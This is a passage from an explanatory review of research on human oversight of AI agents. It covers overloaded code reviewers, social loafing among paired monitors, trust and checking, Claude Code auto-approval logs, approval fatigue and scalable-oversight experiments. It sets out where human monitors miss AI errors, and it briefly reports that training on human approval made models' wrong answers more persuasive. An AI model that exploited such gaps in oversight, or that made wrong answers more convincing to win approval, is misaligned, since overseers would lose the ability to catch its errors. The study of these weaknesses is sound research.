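The tool raised output per minute by 63%, but the developers didn't feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect the agents. They also didn't have to review the code. The experiment therefore shows that a good display lets people keep more agents busy, but it provides little evidence of how well they would check the results.

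Running an agent also competes with the person's other work. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) found that people who turned to something else while an agent worked still had to keep an eye on it, because it might finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. In *Sidekick* (2026), 30 people did arithmetic for points while an agent filled in a spreadsheet with two planted errors. In pilot tests, people overlooked the agent's errors when the penalty for them was small and avoided using the agent when the penalty was large, so the researchers set it at 12 points, compared with one point earned for a correct sum.

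People often miss errors even when they have only one agent to watch. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people working with an agent got one of nine attempts wrong on one task, five of ten on another and ten of twelve on a third. But many of them expected to do other things while such an agent ran.

None of these studies gave people different numbers of agents to watch and counted the errors they missed. The worked example shows what would happen if people could check only a fixed amount, but nobody has yet measured the size of the effect for AI agents.

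### A company where output doubled

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can review, and notes that this can go unnoticed long before anything fails. One example is the software company that He and colleagues followed, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61. Not all of this growth is due to AI, and He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

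As the load on each reviewer doubled, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Similarly, the overseer in the worked example makes 15 careful checks an hour however much output arrives. Automated reviewers took on much of the reviewing that people did not do, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

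After allowing for author, month and size, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. They were also no less likely to receive a human review. The decline in review therefore seems to reflect the volume of work more than special confidence in AI.

The company's nearly stable merge rate is weak evidence of code quality, since more lenient reviewing would also keep it high. Its stable revert rate (the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones) is better evidence, because developers would have had to undo more changes if much more of the code had been badly broken.

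A steady revert rate can't show that review still works, because developers undo only the faults they notice. Suppose four changes in every 100 are faulty. Reviewers stop two of them, and developers later notice and undo a third, which leaves one fault in the product. If overloaded reviewers stop only one, three faulty changes get in. If busy developers again notice and undo one, the revert rate is still 1%, but two faults remain.

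Developers also fix many faults with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, but the data don't show which files each fix touched.

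Rapid growth also pushes the revert rate down. Developers revert a change some time after merging it, and by then the monthly total of merged changes has grown, so the same number of reverts makes up a smaller share. The automated reviewers may also have helped keep the rate stable by catching faults that people no longer looked for.

Public code shows a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds that among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, the share fell only to 40%. The rate for pull requests without signs of AI stayed near 80%, but fleet operators were already well below that before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole gap.

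Lack of time may not be the only reason for light review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although outsiders' work would seem to need more checking.

### Two overseers on the same output

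Adding overseers is the obvious remedy when one person has too much to check. If two people each catch 80% of errors, and neither is more likely to miss an error that the other missed, together they catch 96%.

That assumes both check everything. With five agents in the worked example, two overseers can together make 30 checks an hour on 50 outputs. If they divide the outputs between them, they catch 48% of the errors, but if both check the same 15 outputs, they catch only 29%. Overseers usually catch more errors by checking a new output than by rechecking one.

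Two people can also miss the same errors. If 80% of errors are obvious and catching the other 20% takes knowledge neither person has, the two together catch 80%, the same as either would alone.

People who share a task may also put less effort into it, which psychologists call social loafing. Early studies of flight crews suggested that this could cancel the benefit of a second person. In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, a student working alone with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report. Two students working independently should both miss only about 17%. But a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's simulation, and Mosier and colleagues found no clear benefit for crews of professional pilots in 2001.

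Skitka and colleagues did not record how often each person checked, so it is unclear whether the students loafed or simply missed the same events. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) did, and found that people who believed a partner shared the monitoring checked the automation less often than people who believed they were alone. But those working alone checked almost everything, so pairs had little room to do better.

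*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who shared the monitoring. The 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. While ordering chemicals and changing coolant, they had to monitor a system that made 144 diagnoses. Verifying each one required opening two readings. Participants in the shared condition learned that the person next to them was also monitoring the system and that only the team's result would count.

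| | Diagnoses fully checked, of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 84.6 | 59% |
| Pair together | 125.0 | 87% |
| Pair, if each had checked independently as often as a person alone | about 137 | 95% |

Two people who each check 59% of diagnoses independently would cover about 120 between them, slightly fewer than the pairs did. So the pairs fell short of 137 because each member checked less than people working alone, not because they kept checking the same diagnoses. This difference grew over time, as people working alone checked slightly more and members of pairs slightly less.

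Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the gain from adding a second person. Pairs checked 11% more diagnoses than individuals did. This difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not whether they would detect a failure.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), a later experiment by the same lead author, did include failures. People who shared the monitoring caught 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When people sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as those working alone, and pairs then did better than individuals. This suggests that people check less when they share the task partly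 because nobody can see what each person contributes.

If people loaf enough, adding more of them could even make detection worse. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied the security of nuclear sites, in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. If the overseer's detection rate of 80% fell by 15 percentage points with each new colleague, two people would catch 88% of errors, four would catch 82%, and five would catch 67%, which is less than the 80% one person would catch alone.

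The 15% is an assumption, and nobody knows whether loafing keeps growing at that rate. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment with 140 people in 32 teams in which a weaker sense of responsibility helped explain the effect of team size on loafing. But those teams were brainstorming, and people may behave differently when looking for errors.

### Checking after a robot or another person

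Overseers often check work one after another. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people loaf when the first checker is a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects, and about a quarter of the images contained at least one. Students in the robot group saw the images with red marks from a robot that only appeared to inspect the boards. The marks showed every defect in the first 240 images and all but five in the last 80.

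Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while students who followed the robot found 3.3, but both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and spent about the same time on it. Cymek and colleagues think the students who followed the robot looked at the boards without taking in what they saw. If so, a record of what an overseer opened and for how long would not reveal this inattention.

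The result is suggestive but not firm. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result could also reflect the rarity of unmarked defects rather than loafing. The robot's partners had gone through 240 images without one, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, as the baggage-screening experiment showed.

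The robot was still well worth using. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the people working with it found about three more, so together they caught about 94 if those people left its marks in place. Students working alone found about 77, or 80%.

A second checker seems to reduce her effort more when she can see what the first one found. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors in sequence. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they could not see the first inspectors' marks. When they could see the marks, they searched for less time than the first inspectors but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Their shorter searches may therefore partly reflect sensible use of the marks. Pairs found more targets than individuals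 in both experiments.

The first checker's reliability matters too. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, argued that people's effort in a backup system depends on how reliable they think its other parts are. Cymek describes an experiment in which people who checked a document after someone else spent less time and missed more errors when the first person was highly reliable, but not when that person was less reliable.

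People sometimes work harder than usual to make up for a weak partner, which psychologists call social compensation. They can do this only if they know the partner is weak. In another study that Cymek describes, people looked for flaws in images of a copper component after a first inspector who had found only 66% of them. Those who had heard that this inspector was highly experienced found as many flaws as those who had not, apparently because they could see what he had missed. Evidence of errors can therefore outweigh a good reputation, but the study doesn't show that anyone worked harder than they would have alone.

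A code reviewer often has no such evidence. If a colleague has approved a change without comment, she can't tell whether he read it carefully, so she may relax when she ought to compensate. A reviewer who sees an automated review first is in much the same position as the second inspectors who saw the marks. Automated reviewers covered most of the company's pull requests by the end of He and colleagues' study, but the data don't show whether people read those changes less closely as a result.

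When AI models check each other, as the copies of Claude did in the Bun rewrite, the larger concern is that they will all miss the same kinds of error. If they do, ten reviews may catch little more than a single review would.

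## Do people who trust an AI more check it less?

How much an overseer checks may depend on her attitude to the system as well as on her workload and her colleagues. Burgess's formula and Nguyen's account of trust both imply that people who trust an AI more will check it less. Surveys, experiments and usage logs have given conflicting results on this.

### What people say

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, mostly students who used chatbots often. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements: that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers, and that they double-checked its information before acting on it. About 37% agreed with the first and 67% with the second. The correlation between the two ratings was .01 (95% confidence interval −.15 to .17), so Pyae found no detectable link between how much people trusted the chatbot and how much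 they said they checked it.

The survey could easily have missed a weak link. With 153 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .23, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. It also measured trust and checking with one question each, and careless or inconsistent answers to a single question pull a correlation towards zero. If only 60% of the variation in each answer reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of −.25 would show up as −.15, which is inside Pyae's interval.

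Five people gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, so they may not have been reading them. Someone who picks 5 every time seems to trust a lot and check a lot, which hides a negative link. Without these five, the correlation was −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04. Pyae treats this as confirming the original result. The interval is compatible with no link, but also with a modest negative one, the direction Burgess and Nguyen would expect.

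The written answers suggest why trust and checking might not be closely linked. One participant wrote that they "usually trust" the chatbot's response but "always check" it. Pyae compares this kind of checking to proofreading, which people do out of habit even when they don't suspect a mistake. Checking also varies with what people use a chatbot for. About 68% said they always verified facts, but only 37% said they always verified creative ideas.

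Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, asked 63 students, researchers and professionals about an AI tool that helps with literature reviews. The tool pauses at certain points until the researcher makes a decision about its draft. Yet after a short trial, 22 of the 63 (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. With so few people, the true share among similar users could be from about 24% to 47%.

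This question combined trust and checking, so we can't tell from the answers whether one affects the other. The answers also record only what people say they would do. Someone who says she would skip the checks might look more carefully when her own name is on the review. Another person might say she would check but then click through a checkpoint without reading, since it only forces her to stop.

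### What people do in experiments

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, recorded whether people checked an AI's sources. In March 2024, 303 online participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. About two thirds of the participants saw answers with one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it.

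Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 58% of the people who saw citations never checked any. These figures may overstate checking, since a recorded check may have been just a glance at a web address. But participants could also have looked an answer up elsewhere or already known it.

People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that doubt leads people to check. But participants rated each answer after having the chance to check it, so what they found may have lowered their trust. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the links came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer. People trusted answers with these random citations more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant ones. Since nobody could tell random citations from relevant ones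 without checking, the difference suggests that checking lowered some people's trust, unless the groups happened to differ by chance.

In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

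Most participants could consult an AI assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random selection of questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. Because the researchers planned the errors, the results don't depend on GPT-4o's own accuracy.

In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant got 46% of the questions right. People with it got 71% right when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong. They were also more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

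The figure of 80% exaggerates how much the assistant misled people. People without it got 54% of the questions wrong, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have made the same mistake alone. A better estimate comes from comparing the randomly assigned groups, where the assistant's wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Some people may also have worked through a question, made the tempting mistake and then found that the assistant gave the same answer. The experiment would count them as having surrendered even though they had checked the answer.

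People who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for people one standard deviation higher in trust. At that ratio, someone who would otherwise follow 80% of the wrong answers would follow about 93%. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so relying on the assistant may have affected their ratings.

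*Warning people about the risk of AI error* similarly reports that people who accepted more of an AI's biased advice in a classification task tended to have more trust in the use of AI in health care (r = .35). These results suggest that people who trust AI more rely on it more when it is wrong, but neither experiment shows whether they checked less.

### Bonuses and feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents for each right answer, along with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each question whether they had been right. All participants answered one of the seven questions without the assistant.

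| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong AI answers rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Questions answered correctly when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Questions answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Questions answered correctly without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People who got the bonus and feedback rejected more of the wrong answers and followed more of the right ones, so they did not simply become more suspicious. Their rates for following right answers and rejecting wrong ones add up to 134.5%, compared with 107.6% for the other group and 100% for random acceptance. Shaw and Nave's analysis found no reliable sign that people without the bonus and feedback could tell right answers from wrong ones.

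Wrong answers from the AI still made people less accurate. People given the bonus and feedback were 18.7 points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it, compared with 11.7 points for the other group. Each person answered only one question without the AI, so the larger drop could be due to chance. The bonus and feedback made people more accurate in general, including when they worked alone, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from wrong answers.

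The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. If the feedback made people reject more wrong answers, they were responding to evidence of error, so their trust wasn't entirely blind. But they had little evidence to learn from. At the rates in the first experiment, a participant would have consulted the assistant on about three questions and received one or two wrong answers.

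In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered the accuracy of people working without the AI from 47% to 33%. Among people under time pressure who had used the AI at least twice, accuracy was 71% when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong.

### Teachers who corrected an AI less

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers would correct a wrong mark differently if they thought an AI had given it. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five parts of the answer were correct. Some saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI, and then asked what mark the teacher would give.

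When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.39 points from the fair one, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. Teachers who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points away, so on average both groups corrected part of the error.

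When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but this estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, −0.63 to 0.41 points, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

The teachers expressed little trust in AI graders. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.0. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. Skitka's students similarly underestimated their aid's accuracy, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

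Goulas and colleagues explain the result mainly by how competent the AI seemed. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article about the study, Megalokonomou argues that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". But the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, so greater confidence in its ability can't easily explain why they corrected it less. They gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the ratings may partly reflect those choices.

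The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. It was small and uncertain among the others, but Goulas and colleagues urge caution about these differences because the estimates for some of the groups overlap.

Checking was unusually easy in this experiment because teachers could use the list of correct parts to work out the fair mark in seconds. Some teachers may have checked, seen that the suggested mark was too low and still hesitated to overrule it. The experiment measured the marks they gave, so its results can't separate these teachers from those who never checked.

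### What usage logs record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn on full auto-approval.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
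| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work, which lasts until Claude finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it. The median turn takes about 45 seconds, and a session can contain many turns.

As people gain experience, they auto-approve more actions but also interrupt more often, and Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight. In its view, they stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a news site, emphasizes how small the change is, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate is nearly double that of new users, but still only about 9 in every 100 turns.

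### Approving each action and intervening when needed

An overseer who approves each action can stop a harmful command before it runs, and if she looks away, the agent waits. But approving 200 actions at five seconds each takes her about 17 minutes. She may also find each step reasonable and fail to notice that the steps together are producing the wrong program.

People can approve an action without checking it, which defeats the main purpose of asking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

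An overseer who intervenes when needed watches while the agent works. She can focus on the most important parts and judge the work as a whole. For example, the engineer who rewrote Bun changed Claude's instructions when he saw it putting in empty placeholders. But the agent keeps working even when she looks away, and she has to notice problems without being asked to look, which people in the flight simulators often failed to do.

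An overseer can also intervene too late. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions Claude takes through its API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own software, appear irreversible. One example is emailing a customer. Stopping the agent afterward doesn't help, so intervening when needed works best when the overseer can undo mistakes. Software developers can usually test and review code before releasing it, but Anthropic notes that the shift to this kind of oversight may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

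### Other explanations for the change

Experienced users may differ from new ones for reasons unrelated to learning. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Even the earliest of them would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the company published its results in February 2026. People who disliked or didn't trust the tool probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

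This kind of selection could produce the whole rise in auto-approval even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose 20% of new users always use auto-approval and the rest never do. If those who use it are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of the people who get there. Following the same people over time would show whether their behaviour changes.

Anthropic acknowledges that the default setting also matters. Everyone starts with manual approval, so auto-approval can only become more common as people discover the setting and choose it. Some users may have wanted it from the start.

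The switch to auto-approval could itself make interruptions more common, because a user who approves each action can stop Claude by refusing permission, while one who has turned on auto-approval has to interrupt. Assuming both kinds of session had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with auto-approval and only 1% without it for this to explain the whole rise from 5% to 9%. The difference is probably smaller, so something else may also have contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

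Better models could also justify less checking. Anthropic found that Claude's longest turns grew smoothly in length between October and January, without jumping when it released new models. It takes this as evidence that better models weren't the only cause of the growth. But the finding concerns how long Claude worked, not how often people used auto-approval. Growth could also look smooth if users take weeks to adjust to a better model.

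Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff who stepped in less often because Claude made fewer mistakes would have been responding sensibly. This fall doesn't contradict the rise in interruptions among users in general, because the staff figure is per session and the figure for users in general is per turn. A person who interrupts 5% of 60 turns does so three times in a session, while one who interrupts 9% of 20 longer turns does so about twice.

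### Does an interruption catch an error?

People often interrupt Claude for reasons other than mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to give context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

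Anthropic did not count the errors that users missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from these figures. Frequent interruptions may mean that a user is catching many errors, or that Claude is making more of them. A user who never interrupts may be ignoring the work, or may read all of it carefully after Claude has finished. If she reads it in another program, the logs may not show that she checked it.

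Anthropic also studied its own product, using data that outsiders can't examine. It benefits commercially if customers let Claude do more, and it argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. That doesn't make its figures wrong, and it published most of the caveats itself. But the evidence that experienced users still monitor Claude well is weaker than the evidence that they individually approve fewer of its actions.

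### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different things, so both results could be true. Pyae asked whether people who trust chatbots more in general check more or less than other people. Ding and colleagues looked at whether people had checked particular answers.

Suppose a lawyer checks 70% of the chatbot answers she trusts and all of the ones she doubts. A man who uses the same chatbot for recipes checks 10% of the answers he trusts and 40% of the ones he doubts. Both check less when they trust an answer. But the lawyer may trust the chatbot more overall, perhaps because her checks have usually confirmed its answers. A survey would then find that the person who trusts the chatbot more also checks it more.

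This helps explain why Shaw and Nave found a clear link between trust and reliance while Pyae found none between trust and checking. Everyone in Shaw and Nave's experiments answered the same kind of question with the same assistant, so differences in what people use AI for could not hide the link. Pyae's respondents used AI for their own purposes, and some had much more to lose from an error than others.

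People may also check less than they say. Two thirds of Pyae's respondents said they double-checked information before acting on it, while Ding and colleagues' participants looked at the citations for only a tenth of the answers that had them. Some respondents may have described what they think they should do, and even honest reports can be wrong, as when the airline pilots remembered cues that had not been there. The comparison is rough, though, because Ding and colleagues' participants were asking questions for an experiment and did not need to act on the answers.

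The logs record what people did at work, but not what they thought of Claude. Anthropic describes the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign of growing trust, but its figures show only that reliance grew. Some users may have come to trust Claude more, while others may have tired of clicking "approve" or become confident that they could find mistakes afterwards.

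## What happens when overseers cannot judge the output themselves?

A user who lets Claude work alone and expects to find any mistakes afterwards is assuming she can recognise them. She may fail to if she has too little time, knows too little about the subject, or has no accessible facts to compare the output with.

Suppose an AI model has produced 100 wrong outputs. An overseer could recognise 50 of them given enough time. Another 30 contain errors that only a specialist would notice, such as a dose that is dangerous for people with a rare condition. The last 20 are claims she can't yet check against anything, such as a forecast of next year's sales.

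| Obstacle | Wrong outputs | Caught in a quick look | Caught with unlimited time | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | 50 | 25 | 50 | More time |
| Too little knowledge | 30 | 0 | 0 | Training, or a specialist |
| No accessible fact | 20 | 0 | 0 | Waiting, or a test that produces the fact |
| All | 100 | 25 | 50 | |

The overseer's detection rate is 25% after a quick look and can rise to 50% with more time, but checking beyond that point takes effort without preventing any further loss. Someone with a year to spare could study the subject, so the first two obstacles overlap a little, but rereading the same output won't teach her what she doesn't know. As Hardwig argued, everyone depends on experts for much of what they believe, so most overseers will eventually have to check work they don't know enough to judge.

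### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways people can judge AI systems that know or can do more than they do. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model or people working alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

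Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for part of the result, which is that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

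Difficult questions could also produce this pattern, since people who are stuck ask more questions and may still get the answer wrong. The pattern also didn't appear in a second test, which used long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants would seldom have known those answers themselves, so the strategy can't explain any gain there. But the strategy does show that a team can do better than either of its members alone without anyone evaluating the model's arguments.

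Accepting model answers that people cannot judge stops being oversight as models improve. Suppose a person faces 100 questions, knows the answers to 40, and accepts the model's answers to the other 60.

| Model | Wrong on the 40 she knows | Wrong on the 60 she doesn't | Model alone | Person and model | Model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 16 | 24 | 60% | 76% | 16 of 40 |
| Better | 2 | 18 | 80% | 82% | 2 of 20 |
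| Better still | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 0 of 10 |

With the weak model, she corrects 16 errors and the team does much better than the model alone. If the model then improves first on the questions people can answer, it stops making the only mistakes she can catch, and its remaining errors are all on questions where she defers. In the last row she adds nothing, although the team's score is the highest yet. Someone who tracked only that score would see steady progress while her detection rate fell from 40% to zero. Harder questions have a similar effect, because she knows fewer of the answers.

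### Two experiments with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 online participants chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering four questions each. Half of them also saw arguments the model had written for both answers. In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read an answer from GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes researching it online, and then gave their final judgement. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six questions written by the model to guide their research.

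| Answers correct | Without the extra help | With the extra help | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: arguments for both sides | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| Main experiment: research questions | 74% | 73% | 75% |

In the first experiment, people without the extra arguments did significantly worse than the model they consulted. In the main experiment, after 20 minutes of research per question, both groups were about as accurate as someone who had accepted every answer unread. The research questions made no significant difference overall. Among the first 67 participants, those who received them did slightly worse (72% against 74%), but the other 39 showed no such difference.

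Participants' confidence rose much more than their ability to catch errors might justify. Before they saw the model's answers, they gave the correct option an average probability of roughly 54%. By the end, that average was about 79% without the research questions and 76% with them. Research also made both groups more confident in the model's wrong answers.

Their research was of some use, because they moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. Accuracy alone can hide this difference. Someone who accepted 90% of the right answers and rejected 26% of the wrong ones would also score 74%, but the two rates add up to 116%, more than the 100% expected from accepting answers at random.

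Several participants said they became more confident in an answer because they had found nothing against it. One reported no "information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". How reassuring this should be depends on how often research exposes wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and research never contradicts a right answer. If research exposes 80% of wrong answers, finding nothing raises the probability that the answer is right to 94%. If it exposes only 10%, the probability rises only to 77%. Domain experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions on the wrong answers would have pointed a nonexpert in a useful direction.

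Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Bias is a plausible explanation, because someone who weighed the evidence well should become at least slightly less sure of wrong answers on average. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and misleading search results on a few of them could have had a large effect on the result. The experiment also had no group that did its research before seeing the model's answer. Such a group would have helped to separate bias from lack of knowledge.

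Both models date from 2023, and the methods were simple. Recchia and colleagues don't claim that stronger methods, such as a debate of several rounds between two copies of a model, would fail. But they say they know of no published test in which such a method helped human judges more than simply being told a leading model's best answer.

### Confidence in one's own checks

A small study at a German technical college also found a gap between confidence and accuracy. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four mathematical problems, ranging from a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. Accuracy on the hardest problem was 47.8%, or 11 of 23 people.

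In the study's summary, people's confidence exceeded their performance by 32.2 percentage points, which implies confidence of 80.0%. The summary also lists confidence in verification as 68.1% and a 34.6-point gap between belief and performance on the hardest problems. So people's confidence was well above their accuracy on any of these measures, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The comparison is also rough for other reasons. With 23 people, the true accuracy of similar participants could be anywhere from about 29% to 67%. Only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated whether its solution was correct and whether they could prove it, so the confidence and accuracy figures may describe different people. Hümmer and colleagues present their results as exploratory. They used a convenience sample with no control group and ran no statistical tests, and some participants left between surveys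 while others joined.

### Sources, passages and explanations

If the relevant fact exists but takes time to find, a tool can find it for the overseer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. The 162 participants, all members of the US public, each judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most words with the answer, and a third saw another AI's explanation of the answer.

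| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The calculated rows are worked out from the two rows above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people with explanations accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for many of the errors they missed. But they caught only about half as many errors as the other groups and felt just as confident.

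The paragraphs saved time without lowering the detection rate, though people who saw them also rejected more correct answers. On answers that summarised or listed several points, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with an explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the paragraphs, but that difference could have been due to chance. A short extract can leave out a fact the overseer needs, and she can't make up for that by reading the extract carefully.

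This was a hard test for AI explanations. Participants read that the second AI would say whether it thought an answer was correct, but it was instructed to justify the answer, though it sometimes pointed out the error anyway. The wrong answers were also made up, because the AI's real answers had all been accurate, and they were designed to be plausible. An overseer who can't check an explanation has to take it on trust, like the answer itself. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, the explanations that reduced overreliance were easy to check.

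Training could also make wrong answers more convincing. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training language models on human approval made people more likely to accept the models' wrong answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. In 2025, researchers who re-examined the code attributed much of this result to bugs, and they did not find the effect when they fixed the bugs and reran one of the experiments. The effect remains plausible, but the 2024 study is weaker evidence for it than it first seemed.

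### What partial checks can establish

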